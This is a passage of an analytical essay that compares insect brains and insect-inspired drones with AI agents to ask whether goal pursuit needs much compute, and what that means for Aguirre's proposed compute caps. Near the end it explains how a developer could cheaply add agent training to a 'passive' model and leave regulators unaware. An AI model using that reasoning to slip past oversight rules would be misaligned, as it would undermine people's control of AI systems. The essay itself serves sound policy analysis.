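None of the three robots can gather its own energy. The route-following drone flew until its battery ran out, while a bee drinks nectar on the way and takes the rest home. De Croon and colleagues put the power use of an insect's brain at a few milliwatts and that of a microcontroller like the drone's at about 0.4 watts, roughly a hundred times as much.

The robots can't repair themselves either, so a technician has to fix a broken leg or propeller. An insect's body seals small wounds and keeps replacing its worn-out molecules, and the desert ants whose legs experimenters had cut short still walked home on the stumps.

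Robots built on insect principles learn new places more easily than new tasks. After another learning flight, Bee-Nav can return to a different home, but returning home is all it learns, whereas a bumblebee can learn to move a ball to the middle of a platform. Insect-style circuits can be reused for unfamiliar material. *Putting a bug in ML* (Delahunt and Kutz, 2018) trained a model of the moth's sense of smell on the pixels of handwritten digits in place of odours. After one to ten examples of each digit, the model identified 70–80% of new ones correctly. But the experimenters chose the task and labelled the training digits, whereas a bee learns which flowers are worth visiting by tasting them.

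Weather caused Bee-Nav much of its trouble outdoors. Strong wind made the drone lean, which tilted its camera, so Ou and colleagues had to correct the images. The light changed quickly, and the open test site had so few landmarks nearby that they put objects on the ground. A forager with a 70% chance of getting home on each trip would complete ten trips in a row only about 3% of the time. This comparison is harsh on the drone, because missing home by more than half a metre doesn't necessarily mean it is lost, and bees mostly stay in the hive in bad weather. Engineers are making progress with wind. The thesis *Vision and Control for Insect-scale Robots* presents a control system that keeps 10-milligram robots stable in wind using an accelerometer and a tiny camera, without a gyroscope.

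### What the robots add to the argument

A robot's computing power can be measured directly, without estimating how much arithmetic a synapse is worth. A chip limited to 170 million FLOP/s can process the images a drone needs to follow a route home, and a 3.4-kilobyte network can correct a drone's errors at the end of a 100-metre flight. Controlling flapping wings, which is done by cells outside the fly's steering circuit, need not take much more computing power. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that hovers and follows set paths to within about 4 centimetres, using one core of a microcontroller to estimate its position and control its flight.

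This supports the second and third steps for goals held internally, but not the higher grades. Bee-Nav flies home because its operators instruct it to, and it would still do so if home had become worthless. It also doesn't compare possible routes.

The search for a working design took far less computation for these robots than evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP, but it solved a smaller problem. Half an hour of tuning or 85 minutes of simulated flight was enough because people had already chosen the sensors, the possible actions and the measure of success, often drawing on decades of insect research. A fairer test would be to give a learner only raw camera images, direct control of the motors and a reward for getting home, and count how much practice it needed to match Bee-Nav.

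## How far the comparison carries to trained AI systems

The robots solved too small a problem to settle the fifth step of the argument. Large language models are a better test. Developers now train them to work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or command line to pursue a goal written in ordinary language. If the fifth step is right, this training should take little compute compared with the training that gave the models their knowledge.

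Four differences between insects and AI agents could undermine the comparison. Insects provide evidence about the compute needed to run a goal-pursuing system, while a cap on compute would mostly limit training. An insect's senses are matched to its goals, while an agent has to work out what actions are available to it. Insects have a distinct circuit for heading towards a goal, and a language model may have no equivalent. Insects cope with messy surroundings, and agents may not.

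### Running compute and training compute

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps on AI computation in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into anything an AI system produces, counting the training of the model behind it, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Lower thresholds would trigger lighter rules. The table converts these limits into bee equivalents, using the cruder count of 10¹⁷ operations before a bee matures and Shor's central estimate of 13 billion FLOP/s for a bee's brain.

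| Aguirre's rule | Training compute (FLOP) | In bee lifetimes | Running speed (FLOP/s) | In bee brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report the system above this | 10²⁵ | 100 million | 10¹⁸ | 80 million |
| Small systems may escape strict liability (liability without proof of fault), at most up to this | 10²⁶ | 1 billion | 10¹⁹ | 800 million |
| Forbidden above this | 10²⁷ | 10 billion | 10²⁰ | 8 billion |

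The largest Llama 3.1 model uses 16 trillion FLOP/s at twenty tokens a second, so six million copies could work together without reaching the running limit.

The training limit is harder to compare with a bee. Most of a bee's 10¹⁷ operations go to running her brain rather than training it, and most of her skills came from evolution, which used roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP across all animals. The limit is ten orders of magnitude above the first figure and fourteen below the second, so the comparison doesn't show whether a system could be trained to pursue goals within that limit.

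Existing AI agents trained with less computation than the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP can pursue some goals, however much it would take to develop that ability from scratch. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that no AI system had used that much computation in training. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the month before. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that this model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a professional an hour.

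Aguirre's accounting also limits how long an agent can work alone. The total for an output includes the computation for earlier outputs that fed into it, back to the last point where a person made a significant change to the input. If training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the agent runs at the full speed limit, it would use up the rest of its allowance in 58 days. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is far more than one copy of a model needs, it could run for sixteen years.

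### Knowing what the options are

A bee flying home has to choose a heading, and her home vector gets shorter if she has chosen well. But an AI agent debugging a program that crashes may have thousands of possible commands to choose from and no sign of progress until the program works.

If a repair takes five commands in the right order and an agent picks each one from 1,000 possibilities, it has 10¹⁵ sequences to try. An agent that understands the error message, and so considers only three commands at each step, has 243. Both agents could use the same loop of acting, checking and trying again, but only the one that understands the error message would finish.

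This affects how we should read METR's measurements, the most widely used evidence on how well agents pursue long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. The January 2026 estimates are 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 121 for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. These estimates are uncertain, and the range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

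METR says that time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can act alone, so a longer horizon does not necessarily mean greater persistence. An hour-long task is one that takes an hour for experts, who have about five years' relevant experience on average. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, in large part because they write code in one go and look fewer things up, so their knowledge replaces some of the steps.

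The horizon can't separate knowledge from goal pursuit, because better knowledge and better self-correction can lengthen it equally. Consider an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its actions, where any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. If it repairs none, its chance of completing a task of *n* actions is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about half at 69 actions. If the agent knows enough to make half as many mistakes, its chance falls to about half at 138 actions instead. The same is true if it makes as many mistakes as before but notices and repairs half of them.

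METR ran a GPT-5 agent six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed all six times on only one task in 64 and fail all six times on another one in 64. So most failures must come from something about the particular task rather than from random mistakes. Missing knowledge would explain this pattern, but so would an inability to do the kind of planning a task requires.

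### The loop around the model

The fly's steering circuit works for any goal angle. An AI agent has something similar, but outside its neural network. METR combines each model with a scaffold, a program that passes the model's output to tools and the results back to the model. The goal is text in the model's input, and the same scaffold works with any text. Running the scaffold takes almost no computing power.

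Nearly all of the improvement between agents came from the networks rather than the scaffold. Opus 4.5 has a horizon about 90 times as long as GPT-4's, although both worked inside a loop of this kind. When METR ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of testing software, its horizon estimates differed by about a third at most.

Transformers are not designed with separate parts for facts and goals. Agent training adjusts weights that pre-training has already set. Researchers may yet find a distinct goal circuit inside these networks, but for now the best evidence on whether goals are separable from facts is how much computing power agent training takes.

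### A small part of the brain that sets drives

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives another reason to think that goals take little hardware. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, revised in 2026, he divides the human brain by how its parts get their abilities. The "learning subsystem", more than 90% of the volume, includes the cortex, and its output is useless at first but improves with experience. The "steering subsystem", under 10%, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It has inherited instincts and shapes what the rest of the brain learns by sending it reward signals. "Steering" here means directing learning, not turning the body.

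Byrnes sees the same division in the fly, whose odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn. He also compares the telencephalon's share of the brain across vertebrates, since this region largely overlaps with the learning part. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He concludes that recognisably intelligent, flexible behaviour needs a massively scaled-up learning part. This supports the fourth step of the argument, since frogs pursue goals too.

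It supports the fifth step less well, because Byrnes's division of the brain does not separate knowing things from pursuing goals. In his account, the steering part has no direct access to ideas such as debt or popularity. A goal such as getting out of debt needs an inherited drive and a good deal of learned content, so much of the pursuit must happen in the large part of the brain. The small steering part holds the equivalent of a bee's taste for sugar.

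The small steering part is also complicated. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a 2026 preprint, reports that neuron types are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the regions with the most neurons. It proposes that the learning part grows by repeating the same modules, while the steering part grows by adding specialised cells. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes the steering part as a fixed set of rules that evolution "hand-coded". Such a part could take little energy to run and still have required a very long evolutionary search.

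In AI, the closest equivalent to the brain's steering part is the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Byrnes notes that the same learning algorithm can get very good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward and the data. Checking who has won a game of chess takes almost no computing, but learning to win takes a lot. So we can infer little from the size of the steering part about how much training an agent needs.

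### What agent training costs

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers adapt it to useful work, increasingly through reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would do no better than one that used the new methods with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet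 it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

GPT-4.5's pre-training seems to have worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much a model should improve with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or above it. It lost ground because spending on other parts of training had better returns. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

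Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI designed for agent work, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. That is roughly a thirteenth of the training compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is a much weaker software agent. But Kimi K2's design is also more efficient, using only a small part of its weights for each token, so agent training can't fully explain how it does better with less compute.

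These comparisons are what the fifth step predicts. A modest amount of extra training improved agents more than a large amount of extra knowledge did. They still fall short of showing that goal pursuit is cheap to train, for several reasons:

- Every one of these models had a vast amount of pre-training. Even in Epoch AI's cheaper example, pre-training costs ten times as much as post-training. The figures show what it costs to add agent skills to a knowledgeable model, not what those skills would cost by themselves.
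- Post-training improves reasoning in mathematics and science as well as the pursuit of long tasks. Epoch AI's tenfold saving covers the combined effect, and it is a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.
- Post-training's share is growing. When it takes 1 unit of compute for every 100 of pre-training, tripling it raises the total by 2%. Once the two are equal, tripling it doubles the total. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training growing tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months.
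- The figures leave out experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, from projections, $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

The last point resembles the bee's case on a smaller scale, because the final training run got smaller while the computing used to search for a good training method, including all the failed attempts, went up. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, and in September 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

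Some researchers think agents need growing compute just as much as knowledge does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. A simplified version goes like this. Horizons grow with training compute and with better algorithms:

horizon growth = a × (compute growth + algorithm growth)

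If better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, then algorithm growth is some multiple, b, of compute growth:

horizon growth = a × (1 + b) × compute growth

Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

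If they are right, a cap would slow goal pursuit too. But their rule is based on two trends that were both steady from 2019 to 2025, when models were gaining knowledge and agent skills at the same time, so the data can't show which of the two gains came from the compute. They also describe their experimental support as limited.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, suggests that post-training may be a more compute-efficient way to lengthen horizons than pre-training, but also that the gains of 2024 and 2025 may have been a one-time boost from easy improvements. METR's later data fit the first possibility better. Horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019 on, but every 89 days from 2024 on. Part of this speedup depends on the choice of tasks, since the older task set gives 109 days for the period from 2024 on.

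Researchers could test this directly by training models with different amounts of pre-training and, at each level, different amounts of agent training. They would then give every model long tasks in software invented for the test, with a manual, so that outside knowledge helped as little as possible. If small and large models needed about the same amount of agent training to complete tasks of a given length, goal pursuit would be separable from knowledge, and the results would show how much computing power it takes. If small models needed far more agent training, or never succeeded, knowledge would be part of what makes an agent work.

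### Whether agency is hard

Neuroscientists who think agency is hard start instead by comparing animals with robots. The essay in The Transmitter that likens agency to vision describes a mouse raiding a pantry day after day, something the most sophisticated robots can't match. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed almost 40 years ago that it is easier to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The essay treats agency as the extreme case of this pattern.

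This is consistent with the evidence that goal pursuit takes little computation to run. However, the essay does challenge the fifth step, because training is a search through possible networks. If robust agency is rare among them, developers will need a lot of compute to find it.

Some of its evidence about language models has held up better than the rest. For example, it said that nobody could yet trust an agent to get through the website of the US National Institutes of Health and submit a grant proposal. METR's horizons have since risen to hours, but its tasks are much tidier than using a government website, because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In this respect, agents seem similar to an animal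 that does well inside its niche. METR's tasks also involve no robots, so they don't test Moravec's point about perception and movement.

GPT-4's horizon may have been short because agency is hard or because developers had hardly tried to train agency. Epoch AI's estimate that post-training once took about 1% of the compute favours the second explanation, at least for software. Byrnes still doubts language models in general. According to a summary of *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he thinks their "book smarts" hide large gaps in their ability to plan and act alone over long periods.

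According to the essay, the hardest part is combining several competing objectives. This can be simple for insects. A fly can weigh sugar against water with a couple of multiplications because evolution has already put hunger and thirst on a common scale. A software agent that has to finish a job quickly, stay within a budget and leave other people's files alone has no such scale built in, so its training has to supply one that works in situations its developers may not foresee. Evidence from insects is least useful for this problem, and a time horizon does not reflect it unless the test penalises the agent for side effects.

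### What a cap would stop

Aguirre wants developers to build tool AI instead of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The website *Keep the Future Human* proposes oversight of compute, two caps, stricter liability and tiered safety standards. Under the tiered standards, a system that is strong in two of the three properties needs registration before training and an approved safety case before release. A system strong in all three needs advance approval of its safety plan and a guarantee that the risk is bounded. Exceeding either cap breaks the rules regardless of the system's properties.

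A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not affect insect-like goal pursuit. Bee-Nav's training took at most about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the limit.

The cap on training compute would mainly hold back the growth of models' knowledge. According to Transformer, each GPT model before GPT-5 was about 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing that trend in 2025 would have taken GPT-5 to 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, which is about the level of the cap. Models below the cap already know a great deal, though, and the largest Llama 3.1 model used less than 4% of it. Under Aguirre's accounting, documents that people wrote add nothing to the total, so an agent can also look things up without counting toward the cap, as long as it knows what to look for.

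The compute cap would do little to stop developers combining pre-training with agent training. If post-training takes between 1% and 10% of the compute, a developer at the cap who gave up agent training altogether could increase the model's pre-training by at most about a tenth. Nobody would give up agent training for so little extra compute. The five-step argument predicts this, at least while post-training's share stays small.

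Aguirre calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool and says that, unless it is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He proposes the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing to keep autonomy, generality and intelligence from being combined. Because he doesn't rely on a cap alone, the argument from insects doesn't refute his plan, though it does refute one that uses only a cap.

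It causes more trouble for one of Aguirre's exemptions. A developer can escape strict liability by showing that a system is "passive", meaning it could do very little by itself even after modest modification. Suppose someone trains a broad, capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP but without agent training. Adding post-training worth 1% of that would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or 116 days on a cluster running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Aguirre would require a remote regulator's permission only for hardware ten times as fast. His rules also count the original training, so the modified model would legally be a 10²⁶ FLOP system, but a regulator would have to find out that someone had modified it.

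The 1% figure comes from models that were mostly not good agents, and a strong agent would probably take more than that. Even so, Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be short-sighted and weak at planning, or building pure question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. For either approach to work, its effects would have to last through later training by other people.

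A fixed cap also gets weaker with time:

- Aguirre cites a study in which reaching a given performance in image recognition took 2.5 times less computation each year. If that held for the most capable systems, 10²⁷ FLOP would buy in five years what 10²⁹ buys now. He would let an international agency lower the limit.
- Models that a developer trains and then discards don't count towards the total. Companies could keep spending on experiments and improve their methods while each finished model stayed under the cap. In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, training compute would stop growing but the algorithms would continue to improve.
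- Epoch AI finds that capabilities at the frontier are likely to be widely available in under a year, in open models that can run on a personal computer.

By the same cruder method that gives a bee 10¹⁷ operations, a human brain performs about 2 × 10²⁵ before maturity, so the cap would allow about fifty times that many. Byrnes's estimate is lower. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what one gaming graphics card can do, a very conservative upper bound for running human-level AI. Thirty years at that speed comes to about 10²³ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the cap. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he takes seriously the old scenario in which a small team builds such a system with very little compute.

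A commenter objected that the figure may be too low for real hardware, because the brain's signals are sparse and graphics cards run neural circuits very differently. Nobody has a learning method as efficient as the brain's, and finding one may take a lot of searching. But if someone found one, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not prevent goal pursuit, broad knowledge, or the combination of the two.

### Goal pursuit without knowledge

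Goal pursuit that takes little compute may not be worth capping. A bee can pursue only what her senses and instincts lead her to, and a more persistent Bee-Nav drone would only be better at getting home. Aguirre sees the most acute risks in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so withholding any one of the three would be enough to avoid those risks. He counts an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, among the least problematic systems. Someone who accepts all five steps of the argument can therefore still support a cap on compute. If knowledge is the part that takes the compute, a cap restricts something that dangerous systems need.

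Some systems are exceptions and need separate rules, because they can be dangerous with very little compute. A computer worm spreads from machine to machine with almost no computation, because its author has built in the little information it needs. Aguirre would forbid self-replicating systems outright for this kind of reason. He would also put an expert virology system under stricter rules, even if it were narrow and passive.

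The reply also depends on where the cap is. By 2025, models trained with at most 10²⁷ FLOP already had broad knowledge and could do hours of a professional's work in software, so a cap at that level would only stop the combination from growing. Preventing it would probably take a cap below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Kimi K2, which is less than Aguirre's threshold for reporting. Such a cap would also forbid the broad, passive question-answering systems that he wants people to have, because it would restrict the knowledge that tool AI needs while barely limiting autonomy.
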